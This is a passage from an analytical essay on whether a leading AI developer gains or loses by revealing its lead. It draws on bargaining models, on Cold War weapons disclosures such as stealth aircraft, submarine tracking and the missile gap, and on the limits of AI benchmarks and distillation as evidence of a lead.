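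The laggard gains useful technology without paying for research, and the leader no longer has to worry about being overtaken. Both suffer fewer accidents. But when the prize is large, and ordinary discoveries are valuable enough to keep even a distant laggard working, the bargain holds only at certain gaps. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, with the gap measured in discoveries, the two sides choose as follows:

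| Gap | Laggard | Leader | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race | Would keep the bargain | Race |
| 2 | Keeps the bargain | Keeps the bargain | No race |
| 3 or more | Would keep the bargain | Prefers to stop sharing | Race |

The bargain fails when the laggard is one discovery behind, because it has too good a chance of winning to give up, and when the leader is three ahead, because the leader has too little to fear from a race to keep offering something in return for restraint. Surprisingly, higher stakes can help the two sides agree. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's cost from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept the bargain whatever the gap, but the leader would always refuse because it had less to lose in a race.

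Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing technology with it works. If the leader sends money instead of technology, the gap keeps growing until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before it falls that far behind, and a leader that foresees the laggard's move will stop paying even sooner, so the deal may never begin. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to punish the leader for breaking its promise.

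The bargain can hold without complete openness. For some parameter values, it holds even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, particularly when accidents would do serious harm or transformative AI is far off. It can also hold if the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, as long as the leader shares something on a fixed schedule.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop nuclear weapons technology from spreading. Many countries without the bomb objected, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building one within a decade. The superpowers then added provisions on sharing civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager argue that these countries won concessions because they were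 close enough to building a bomb, though most of them were too far from it to turn the concessions down.

The example is contested. Stafford and Trager cite a historian, Swango, who denies that the treaty was a trade of this kind. They also cite studies that link civilian nuclear assistance to a greater chance that a country will seek weapons. The leading states already had nuclear weapons in 1968, whereas nobody in the model has reached transformative AI yet.

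### Showing an overwhelming lead before offering terms

If a leader shows an overwhelming lead before offering terms, its rival may no longer trust the offer. Suppose a laggard believes it is two discoveries behind and would accept Stafford and Trager's bargain. The leader then reveals that the gap is five. The laggard now wants the deal even more, but it also sees that the leader has little reason to keep sharing, so it continues its own research. The models assume that both sides know the gap from the start, so this scenario is an inference from their results.

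*Cooperating against Catastrophe* points the same way. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, the value to a leader at the safety threshold of letting its rival catch up and then pacing is

1/3 + exp(−6 × gap)/15.

Racing is worth 0.345 to the leader, so it slows down only if the gap is below about 0.29. At that gap, it earns roughly 2.4 times as much as its rival. With a larger lead, the leader would have to give up too much by slowing down. A rival that learns of such a lead should expect the leader to keep racing, whatever it promises. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's proposed deal, which the leader would offer once its victory is clear.

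Showing the lead first does less harm in some conditions. In the same example, if the hazard is above 1, the leader at the threshold prefers to slow down no matter how far ahead it is. In *The IAEA Solution*, if accidents do enough damage, the leader keeps sharing even with a hopeless laggard, to stop it from causing accidents of its own. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a distant laggard quits without any deal. Showing the lead can even save a deal when the laggard thinks it is only one discovery behind and learns that it is two behind.

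A leader has a better chance of a deal if it offers terms while its lead is still moderate and puts evaluators or scheduled transfers in place before the gap grows. If it is too far ahead, something outside the bargain has to hold it to its promise. A court could enforce a contract between two companies in the same country, but no court has that power over two rival states.

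## Whether a lead can be shown convincingly without giving it away

The most convincing evidence of a lead is often the most useful to a competitor trying to catch up. Governments faced this problem with secret weapons long before AI companies did with unreleased models.

### Weapons that lose their value once a rival knows

Some weapons work only while the enemy is unaware of a flaw in its own defences. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, give the example of a reported American effort to disable North Korean missiles by cyberattack and electronic interference. North Korea could repair the flaws this method exploits if it learned of them. A government that keeps such a weapon secret cannot deter anyone with it. If it only claims to have the weapon, the enemy may suspect a bluff, but proving the claim may show the enemy what to repair.

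Most earlier scholars thought that governments had little reason to reveal weapons of this kind. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that a government may gain politically by revealing one during a long peacetime rivalry. They expect governments to do this when they could duplicate the capability and when the rival might struggle to respond. Long explained the reasoning in a 2021 International Security podcast episode, *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*. A government with several ways of doing the same job can lose one and still do that job, and if the rival needs years to fix the flaw that the capability exploits, the government keeps its advantage for those years. By this reasoning, a government should keep a unique capability secret if the rival could quickly counter it.

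In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the United States published radio messages it had intercepted from Soviet air defences. The messages exposed a Soviet lie about the incident, but publishing them also revealed that the Americans were listening. Green and Long suggest that the United States could accept this because it had other ways to listen, and because the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

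Green and Long's main case is the American ability to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States kept this ability secret because it had few other sources of such good warning of a war and expected the Soviets to fix the problem once they knew. A spy ring led by John Walker then gave the secret away. The Soviet navy built missiles with a longer range and moved its submarines closer to home, where it could protect them. By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of its tracking ability, and its admirals discussed it openly before Congress because they were now confident that the Soviets would find it very hard to build quiet submarines, even with the warning. A former American policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to "show the Soviets the mountain" of American military industry and convince them that it was too high to climb.

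This is the argument that publicizing a lead discourages rivals, applied to submarines. Long thinks the publicity was fairly effective, but the policymaker's remark is evidence only of what Washington intended. Soviet leaders already knew from Walker how vulnerable their submarines had been, so it is hard to tell how much the testimony added.

Long is more doubtful about revealing a capability in a crisis. The rival can back down, fix the flaw that the capability exploits, and return to the dispute two years later. Displaying an AI lead has the same weakness unless the leader gains something lasting from it before the rival catches up.

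With AI, unlike with these weapons, a rival usually cannot counter a better model by repairing a flaw of its own, so its main response is to build a better model too. Cyberattack is an exception. If a company publishes software flaws to prove that its model can find them, the software's owners can repair those flaws, though the model may go on to find others. For most AI capabilities, the leader needs to know how quickly a rival could copy what it sees.

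### Showing the effect and hiding the method

Green and Long's two conditions concern whether the leader can do without a capability and whether the rival can counter it. A capability that meets both may still spread to the rival or to other countries. David Allison and Stephen Herzog criticised the 2020 article over this danger in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), where Green and Long also replied. The danger of copying is especially important for AI because rivals want the same general capabilities as the leader.

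Green and Long's earlier essay suggests revealing what a weapon can do while hiding how it works, to limit both copying and countermeasures. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, gives similar advice. A navy could reveal that its missiles can hit ships from a certain distance without releasing technical data about the missiles or their sensors. OpenAI did something similar when it published its mathematical manuscripts without the prompts.

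The United States apparently tried to show its lead in stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, without giving it away. Green and Long report that it let the Soviet Union learn that stealth worked, while allegedly feeding the Soviets false information about the details. In 1988 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) found that knowing about the programme might have helped the Soviet Union to focus its research on countermeasures, but the agency had no evidence of a working system.

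The deception may have been only partly responsible. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) cites a 1985 American intelligence estimate that poor sensors, the enormous size of the existing system and slow research would leave Soviet air defences vulnerable to stealth for at least another decade. The United States knew an unusual amount about that research because Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar engineer, had spied for it since 1977. An AI company is unlikely to know as much about how fast its rivals could respond.

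The more complicated a technology is, the less its appearance gives away. In *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons*, an essay from the early Cold War, Brodie distinguishes simple devices from the products of long scientific and engineering work. Simple devices seldom impress anyone and are easy to counter, so a government should almost never show them off. A more complex product, such as a better aircraft, cannot easily be copied even by a rival that knows the general design. An advanced AI model also takes long work to build, but a single improvement in training may be as easy to copy as a simple device.

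Brodie also describes a period when governments barely tried to keep weapons secret. In the nineteenth century, technical journals printed detailed drawings of new guns and warships, and the German manufacturer Krupp invited foreign artillery experts to its tests. Rivals did not always make use of what they saw. By 1851 Prussia had adopted a rifle that soldiers could load quickly while lying down, and it used the rifle in 1864 while fighting beside the Austrians. Austria still had not adopted the rifle when Prussia defeated it in 1866.

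Germany later used other countries' openness to save money on submarines without falling permanently behind. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German navy, preferred to leave the experiments to richer states. Six other powers had about 200 submarines between them while Germany had none. Germany bought its first in 1905, after Krupp had built a successful type for Russia, and it dived as well as the best of the day. A leading country that saw only Germany's low spending could have wrongly concluded that Germany had been discouraged.

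### Displays meant to make a rival spend more

Mahnken, a defence analyst, often wants to provoke rivals rather than discourage them. He uses "selective disclosure" to mean revealing a capability in order to draw a response, preferably an expensive and useless one.

His clearest case involves American projects for very high, very fast aircraft, including the XB-70 bomber. The Soviet Union responded with two very expensive weapons, the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 anti-aircraft missile. The United States never deployed most of the aircraft. It relied instead on B-52 and later B-1 bombers that would fly in low, and the Soviet weapons were poorly suited to stopping them. The Soviet response is good evidence that American projects changed Soviet behaviour, but weaker evidence that anyone planned it, since the United States may simply have dropped aircraft it had once meant to build.

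Stealth also seems to have led to more Soviet spending. After the United States deployed its first stealth aircraft, the F-117, in 1983, the Soviet air defence budget grew by 8 percent a year, according to Mahnken. The Pentagon had announced in 1980 that it was working on stealth but did not show the F-117 publicly until 1988, too late to have caused the increase. The Soviets could have been responding to the announcement, press reports or spying.

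An AI developer would seldom benefit from provoking its rivals in this way. A laggard that spends more on AI usually gets better AI, whereas the MiG-25 could not do the job of an American bomber. The leader would gain only if it could lead the laggard to spend on research that fails. Mahnken suggests that the United States could do this by revealing failed projects from its laboratories. He doubts that making a rival waste money would succeed against China as it did against the Soviet Union, whose economy was much weaker than America's.

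Mahnken says a government should weigh several things before revealing a capability, including how soon it can take its own next step. The same applies to a company. If it has a better model nearly ready, it loses little by showing the current one, because rivals that copy it will still be behind.

### What a rival can infer from silence

A rival can also learn about the gap from a leader's decision to show nothing. Suppose a laggard thinks the leader is equally likely to be 2, 7 or 21 months ahead. The leader knows which is true, can prove it without losing anything and wants the gap to look as large as possible. If leaders never offered proof, the laggard would assume the average, 10 months, so a leader that is 21 months ahead would do better to prove it. But then the laggard knows that a silent leader is only 2 or 7 months ahead, an average of 4.5, so a leader that is 7 months ahead also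 does better to prove it. Only a leader that is 2 months ahead has no reason to offer proof, so the laggard can infer from silence that the gap is 2 months. Economists call this unravelling.

Unravelling is a problem for the policy that *Racing to the precipice* seems to favour, of publicizing large leads and hiding small ones.

Complete unravelling depends on proof being free and available to everyone. Suppose instead that providing proof costs the leader as much as losing several months of apparent lead, perhaps because rivals learn from it. Or suppose that half of all leaders cannot prove anything, and the laggard cannot tell which ones. The outcome changes as follows:

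| Conditions | Who provides proof | The gap a laggard infers from silence |
|---|---|---|
| Proof is free and always possible | Leaders 7 or 21 months ahead | 2 months |
| Proof costs the equivalent of 6 months | Leaders 21 months ahead | 4.5 months |
| Proof costs the equivalent of 17 months | Nobody | 10 months |
| Proof is free, but half of all leaders cannot provide it | Leaders 21 months ahead that can | 7.8 months |

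In the last row, a leader that is 7 months ahead stays silent even if it can prove its lead, because the laggard may mistake it for a leader that is further ahead but can't prove it.

AI companies are closer to the last three rows than to the first. A company can test its own models but not its rivals' unreleased ones, so it may not know how far ahead it is. Even if it does, rivals may not accept any test it could offer as proof. Proving the lead may also shrink it by helping rivals improve.

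A leader may also prefer its lead to look small, for example if it fears sabotage. Weak competitors may reveal what they have too. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, lists weakness on the battlefield as one reason a state might reveal a secret capability in a crisis.

Leaders with the most to show sometimes keep quiet, as in Gill's model, where the follower would learn too much from a very good result. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find another reason for secrecy that applies even when the rival learns nothing technical. In their model, two firms race to develop a product. Each can work on it directly with an old technology, or first do research to find a faster one.

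Suppose two firms are in a race where the old technology takes 5 years on average, and the new one takes 2.5 years to discover and then 1 year to use. While neither firm has the new technology, both should look for it. Once one finds it, the other has about a 14 percent chance of winning if it continues its research, because it must make the same discovery and then still finish first. If it switches to the old technology at once, its chance is about 17 percent. Learning that it is behind therefore helps the firm a little, because it then knows to give up the research, which is faster on average but takes two steps, and gamble on an early success with the old technology.

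A firm that has patented the new technology can also sell its rival a licence. But Kim and Poggi find that firms hide the discovery if the prize is large enough and a patent gives too little protection against a rival that has independently made the same discovery, so a firm that has announced nothing may still have made a breakthrough. When firms in the model cannot see each other's progress, they either continue their research or, after some time, shift some of their resources to the old technology.

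The prize in AI is probably large enough to make this kind of secrecy tempting. If a leading company says nothing, a laggard may reasonably suspect either that the leader has nothing to show or that it has something too valuable to reveal.

### How much an AI result proves

Even a published result may leave the size of the gap unclear. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation in September 2026, reports two scores for Astra on a test of how well models handle unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The scores came from different harnesses, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that included features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working information.

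A rival whose model scores 50 percent with the standard harness would be about 13 points behind OpenAI on a like-for-like comparison, but would seem to be 50 points behind if it compared itself with OpenAI's higher score. Neither figure is false, and the higher score may be a better guide to what customers can do with the model and well-designed software. But that score reflects the quality of both the model and the software, and a rival may be able to match the software much sooner than the model. A score near 100 percent also gives little indication of how much harder a test the model could pass.

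METR's time horizons have a similar limit. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with METR's current tasks. If one company's model had a true horizon of 20 hours and another's had a horizon of 100, METR could not reliably tell them apart with these tasks. This undermines the unravelling argument where it should be strongest, because the company with the largest lead may be unable to prove it.

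A company that reports its own results can choose the test, the harness and the number of attempts, and leave out results it dislikes. Military demonstrations have the same problem. In 1984 the United States announced that an interceptor had destroyed a missile warhead in a test, after three earlier failures. Mahnken says the organisers had illuminated the target to help the interceptor's sensors find it. The test was part of a deception aimed at the Soviet Union. The Defense Department later abandoned the deception, partly because its discovery would have weakened belief in American technology.

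Honest displays can mislead too. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak, who observed that Soviet warships carried their missiles and antennae visibly on deck, while American ships kept missiles inside the hull. The Soviet ships looked more powerful, although the American technology was much better. An AI company can likewise impress people with a task that looks difficult but happens to suit its model.

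An outside evaluator can remove some of these doubts by running the same private test under the same conditions on several companies' models, including unreleased ones. Rivals still have to trust the evaluator, and using an outside evaluator doesn't fix a test that is too easy. A computer-checked proof doesn't require that trust, but it covers only the problem that the model solved.

Giving evaluators more access makes an evaluation more convincing but increases the risk of leaks. *Dual Use Deception*, a study of technologies with both military and civilian uses, argues that inspections carry greater security risks when a technology is closely integrated with a country's other work. A state that proves it is keeping an agreement may expose unrelated capabilities to spies. AI is integrated in this way, and an evaluator who examines a company's training runs to confirm its lead could also see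 the methods behind them. Limiting the evaluator to questioning a finished model reveals less about those methods, but then the evaluator cannot tell what else the company has.

### What a rival gains from seeing or using a model

A convincing display reveals at least that the goal is possible. Brodie argues that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki revealed the most important secret about the atomic bomb, which was that it existed. Soviet leaders already knew this from their own sources, so the bombing mainly confirmed it for them, but governments without good spies learned more from it.

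Brodie adds that the bombing encouraged the United States to relax its secrecy about other details. Disclosure about OpenAI's mathematical results also increased, from a claim that nobody could check to published manuscripts and a figure for computing power. If others doubt a leader's first claim, the leader may end up revealing more than it planned.

A display can also show which approach works. Brodie gives this as one reason for secrecy, since a weapon's design may reflect the ideas that led a government to develop it. OpenAI's figure for computing power is a small example in AI, because it suggests that letting a model work on a problem for a long time improves the results. A rival that had been dividing its money among several approaches could now concentrate on that one.

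Rivals gain most when they can train their own models on a released model's answers, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek tested this in its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) on a model with 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. The model scored 47 percent on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition when DeepSeek improved it by trial and error, and 72.6 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of the much larger R1. R1 itself scored 79.8 percent, so on this test the examples closed more than three-quarters of the gap between the trial-and-error version and R1.

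That is probably close to the best case for a copier. DeepSeek owned R1 and could use its full written reasoning, whereas a company that sells access can hide the reasoning and block customers who appear to be collecting answers in bulk. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained weaker open models on ChatGPT's answers and found a much smaller effect. The models picked up ChatGPT's style, so human judges often rated them highly, but more careful tests showed little improvement on tasks that the collected answers did not cover.

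Distillation therefore helps most when the laggard already has a good model and can collect many detailed answers to the kind of problem it wants to solve. A leader can withhold those answers by showing results without selling access, but it then gives up the revenue and leaves more room for doubt about what its model can do.

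## Nuclear tests and missile claims as displays of a lead

Nuclear weapons and long-range missiles offer unusually good evidence of how a lagging rival reacts to a display, because the American and Russian governments have declassified many of their records. The effect of each display depended on what the leader showed and what the rival already knew. If the rival's spies had already reported the lead, a public display could only confirm their reports or show that the weapon was worse than expected. Sometimes the rival also had unrelated reasons to change course.

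### Hiroshima and the Soviet bomb project

The United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki with another three days later. The bombings were acts of war against Japan, but they also showed the Soviet Union that American scientists had built a working atomic bomb.

Soviet leaders already knew a good deal. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* that in October 1941 a spy passed Moscow a British report that judged a bomb feasible. The government did nothing with it at first, because the German army was approaching Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942.

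By July 1945 the spies had supplied much more. The NKGB's *Letter from the USSR People's Commissar for State Security* (1945), sent by the Soviet security service to Beria, described the main parts of the American plutonium bomb. It predicted a first test on 10 July, with the power of 5,000 tons of TNT. The test took place on 16 July and was three or four times as powerful as predicted. Later that month, at the Potsdam conference, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin's interpreter remembered that Stalin only nodded.

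All this information had not produced a large project. Holloway estimates that about 1,000 people or fewer worked on the Soviet bomb in early 1945. In May, Beria and Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, asked for another 400 at Kurchatov's laboratory. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) put Beria in charge of a special committee with its own funds and authority over all work on uranium, and ordered him to gather more intelligence abroad about atomic bombs. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, many of them miners, in a country that had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war.

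Some of this growth would have come anyway. Beria had been pushing the project forward since he took it over at the end of 1944, and the defeat of Germany had freed people and money. Stalin was also investing heavily in rockets, radar and jet engines, for a war he expected in twenty or thirty years. Three Soviet officials who were at Potsdam remembered him talking there, before Hiroshima, about speeding up the bomb project. But the request for 400 people suggests that the growth the project's leaders were planning in May was tiny compared with what followed. The bombings very probably provoked most of the increase.

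Stalin learned more from the atomic bombings of Japan than he would have from a harmless demonstration. He learned that the bomb worked, that it was more powerful than his spies had reported, and that the United States was willing to use it on a city. Holloway has seen no documents showing that Soviet intelligence knew of the plan to bomb Japan. A display of capability alone might therefore have provoked a weaker reaction.

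The physicist Niels Bohr wanted the United States to tell Stalin about the bomb before using it, as a first step towards international control. Holloway once agreed with Bohr but now doubts that Stalin would have seen the bomb as a common danger. He thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway, and might have taken even a frank statement as a threat. But he still believes that telling Stalin would have been better than saying almost nothing, because it might have left less distrust.

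The United States also hoped that a shortage of uranium would hold the Soviet Union back. In December 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, claimed that it controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. At the time of Hiroshima, the Soviet government did not know where its own supply would come from. It searched harder, and in 1946 it found large deposits in the part of Germany it occupied. Eventually about 200,000 people were mining uranium in Eastern Europe. Amodei's plan to deny rivals advanced chips could fail in a similar way, though chips have to be manufactured rather than mined.

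The Soviet Union also copied its rival. The USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946) called for versions of both American bomb types. Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to work quickly. The design came from spies rather than from the bombings, but a public display did help in a smaller way. The United States invited two Soviet observers to its nuclear tests in 1946, and one of them, the physicist Mikhail Meshcheryakov, also watched the first Soviet test in August 1949. Shortly after the explosion, Beria, who distrusted his own scientists, drove over to ask Meshcheryakov whether it looked like the American ones.

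### The Soviet test and Truman's hydrogen bomb

The Soviet government did not announce its 1949 nuclear test. The United States detected it, and the American, British and Canadian governments revealed it in September. According to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, the Soviet news agency attributed the blast to large-scale construction work, but recalled that the foreign minister had claimed in 1947 that the country knew how to make an atomic bomb.

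The news surprised American officials. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken beliefs about arms races, mentions an American estimate that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build a bomb. The bomb was late by the Soviets' own schedule, since Kurchatov had first promised it for 1947.

On 31 January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb. Hydrogen bombs get much of their energy from nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. American work on them had been slow since 1946, mainly because scientists could not study the fusion reaction properly without a full nuclear explosion, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* says the Soviet test gave the project a major push.

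The Soviet test was a major reason for Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, but not the only one. *Truman announces development of H-bomb* (2010) also points to the discovery that Klaus Fuchs, a leading physicist in the American programme, had spied for the Soviet Union. The test did not settle the matter, as the government's main committee of scientific advisers on nuclear weapons opposed the hydrogen bomb. The United States was the leader and was responding to news that its lead was smaller than it had thought, so this was not a case of a lead provoking a rival.

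Truman's announcement then affected the Soviet Union, even though the United States had no hydrogen bomb and had revealed only an intention to build one. *Thermonuclear Milestones* (Goncharov, 1996) reports that Beria's special committee took up the hydrogen bomb within four days of Truman's directive, and that on 26 February the Soviet government adopted a resolution to develop one.

Soviet physicists had recommended going ahead in the summer of 1949, but Beria had not acted on their advice. According to Holloway, Truman's announcement led him to ask for draft decrees. Beria told Stalin that the weapon would be difficult and expensive but that they needed it because the enemy would have it, and Stalin signed at once.

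Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb began before 1950. Fuchs had passed on American ideas in 1948, and two Soviet groups were studying possible designs. By early 1950 Beria's people had finished their first atomic bomb and had more time for the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union would probably have built one eventually without Truman's announcement, but the announcement seems to have made it a priority.

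### Whether the hydrogen-bomb tests were meant to deter

Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the American hydrogen-bomb test of 1952 and the Soviet test of 1953 as cases in which states tried to deter rivals by demonstrating their capabilities, but the American test is a poor example of this.

On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded a hydrogen device called Mike in the Pacific, with the force of about ten million tons of TNT. The National Security Council had decided beforehand that officials would not comment on the hydrogen bomb. Restricted Data (2012), a blog by the historian Alex Wellerstein, reports that President Truman and his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, also insisted on silence after the test. More than 2,500 people had been at the test site, and the news leaked.

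Some officials considered using the news for political effect, but the National Security Council's *Psychological Exploitation of Certain Thermonuclear Developments* (1952) records that the Secretary of Defense thought any announcement unwise at the time. In its press release after the tests, the Atomic Energy Commission admitted only to "experiments contributing to thermonuclear weapons research". Truman told the public about the hydrogen bomb on 7 January 1953, according to *President Truman announces U.S. has developed hydrogen bomb* (2009).

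The Soviet leadership learned little from Mike. A memorandum written after Stalin's death in 1953 shows that Soviet officials thought the test had been at least partly thermonuclear, or involving fusion, but were not sure and did not know its yield. Holloway uses this evidence to reject an older theory that the power of the explosion made the Soviet Union hurry. It also means that its power could not have discouraged them.

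The Soviet test of August 1953 was closer to a display. According to Fakti.bg's *January 31, 1950 Truman wants a hydrogen bomb*, Moscow announced it on 20 August. But its yield was about 400 kilotons, one twenty-fifth of Mike's, and the Soviet Union was announcing that it was catching up, not that it was ahead. If the announcement was meant to deter the United States from further development, it failed, because the Americans ran another series of hydrogen-bomb tests in the spring of 1954.

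This time Soviet aircraft collected radioactive debris, and scientists could tell from it that the bombs were thermonuclear. Holloway thinks the American tests triggered the search that led Soviet physicists to a much more powerful, two-stage design, which they tested in November 1955. They did not get the design from the debris. In a letter shortly before the Soviet test, Kurchatov and others said they did not know whether the Americans had had the same idea, but thought they probably had because of the size of the American explosions. Like the proofs that AI companies publish without disclosing their methods, the explosions showed that a better result was possible without revealing how to get it.

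### Khrushchev's missile claims

The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957, fifteen months before the United States did. That October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Both showed a real lead in rocketry. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then claimed a lead in production too, saying that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The launches made his claim believable, and Americans could not yet check it.

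American intelligence agencies disagreed about how many missiles the Soviet Union had. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists the agencies' 1960 forecasts. By September 1961 they had much better evidence, which they used in a joint estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), that the State Department later published.

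| Estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles ready to fire in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 forecast | 50 |
| CIA, 1960 forecast | 150 |
| Air Force, 1960 forecast | 200 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 |

The 1961 rows count launchers, which could probably fire a second missile some hours after the first.

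Emery-Xu and colleagues write that by 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union only 4. The Soviet figure also appears in a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation. *Are you really in a race?* quotes Ellsberg and attributes the figure to the joint estimate of June 1961, but State Department records show that this estimate gave 50 to 100 launchers. The September estimate gave 10 to 25 and included the possibility that the Soviet Union might be able to fire from only "a few launchers", so four is possible but was not the official finding.

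The belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead became known as the missile gap. The United States responded by building more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a risky programme that might not have happened if both sides' capabilities had been public. Khrushchev's false claims of a lead probably helped provoke the buildup, which gave the United States a real lead.

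But American estimates had been badly wrong before. Estimates in the mid-1950s put the Soviet long-range bomber force in the hundreds, when the Soviet Union had 30 of its M-4 model in 1956 and eventually built only 93. The American bomber fleet grew to more than 2,500 over the same period. The armed services also had their own interests. The Air Force, which would operate the new missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet strength. Gresham reports in a popular history of the episode that the Air Force's bomber and missile command pushed for about 10,000 missiles.

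The timing also limits how much of the build-up the missile gap can explain. The United States had about 40 intercontinental missiles when it learned that the Soviet Union was not ahead, so it completed nearly all of the 1,000 afterwards. The government had ordered some of them earlier, but it could have cancelled many of the rest if fear of a Soviet lead had been its only motive.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest that the Soviet Union built missiles slowly because its leaders knew they were ahead. The State Department's estimate gives a more practical explanation. The first Soviet missile was probably too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, so around 1958 the leadership decided to build only a few and wait for a better model. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of which could hit Europe.

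### What happened when the real leader showed its lead

On 21 October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, the American Deputy Secretary of Defense, made clear in a speech that the United States knew it was ahead. This time the country displaying a lead really had a large one, and its rival had been pretending to be in front. If rivals quit when they are visibly behind, the Soviet Union should have scaled back its plans.

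According to *Are you really in a race?*, Khrushchev had just withdrawn an ultimatum over Germany, and Soviet leaders took the speech as a deliberate humiliation. The essay describes two nuclear tests as the immediate response. One of them, on 30 October, was the largest explosion ever produced, at 50 megatons or more. The speech came only nine days earlier, too late to have caused the bomb's development. The essay also suggests that the speech may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later by convincing Soviet leaders that President Kennedy was reckless and did not want agreements. If that is right, showing the lead raised the overall danger, but the evidence for the link is thin.

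In the longer term, the Soviet Union responded with a huge build-up. Holloway says that after the Cuban crisis Soviet leaders decided to match the United States in numbers, because they thought the Americans would not treat them as equals otherwise. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* admits that American forecasters in the 1960s failed to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,527 intercontinental missile launchers.

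According to the September 1961 estimate, written before the speech, Soviet leaders wanted several hundred intercontinental launchers as soon as practicable, so they would probably have built many more missiles even if Gilpatric had said nothing. His speech is good evidence that showing a large lead did not discourage the Soviet Union, but weaker evidence that it provoked the build-up.

The Soviet belief that the United States was ahead had a similar effect in biological weapons. President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States was giving up these weapons, and his government destroyed its stocks, but the Soviet Union had no way to check this. *Are you really in a race?* reports that the Soviet Union still believed the Americans were ahead in genetics and would break the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Partly for that reason, it secretly broke the treaty itself and built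 the largest biological weapons programme in history.

### Germany and South Africa

The race between the United States and Germany during the Second World War gives reason to doubt that secrecy is safer than display. Neither side knew how far the other had got, and many scientists worked on the American bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. But Germany had decided against a large programme in June 1942. Its leaders expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and needed the workers and materials elsewhere. According to *Are you really in a race?*, the physicist Werner Heisenberg also could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

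The Germans did not know they were behind, so discouragement does not explain their decision. After the war the Allies held Heisenberg and other German physicists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. When news of Hiroshima came over the radio, Heisenberg at first refused to believe the bomb was atomic. Holloway describes how, by the end of the evening, the physicists had accepted the news and were discussing how much material such a bomb would need, which Heisenberg was still unclear about. If the United States had displayed its progress in 1943, Germany might have reconsidered its decision while it still had time to act.

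Emery-Xu and colleagues think the lack of information also affected American attitudes to safety, and that the government put speed first partly because it was uncertain about German progress. Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, shared the worry that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and urged a delay for more calculations. His colleagues found such a disaster improbable, but some went on worrying until the first test. Uncertainty about German progress cannot explain the decision to go ahead with that test, because Germany had surrendered ten weeks earlier. By then the project intended the bomb for use against Japan, so better information about Germany would not necessarily have stopped it.

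South Africa seems to offer a better argument for secrecy. It began working on nuclear weapons in secret in 1971, completed its first in 1979 and had six by 1990, before dismantling them. In their 2023 draft, Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that hiding the programme avoided a race, even though enmity between South Africa and the two superpowers was fairly high. The draft describes the weapons as thermonuclear, but they were fission bombs that worked on the same simple principle as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

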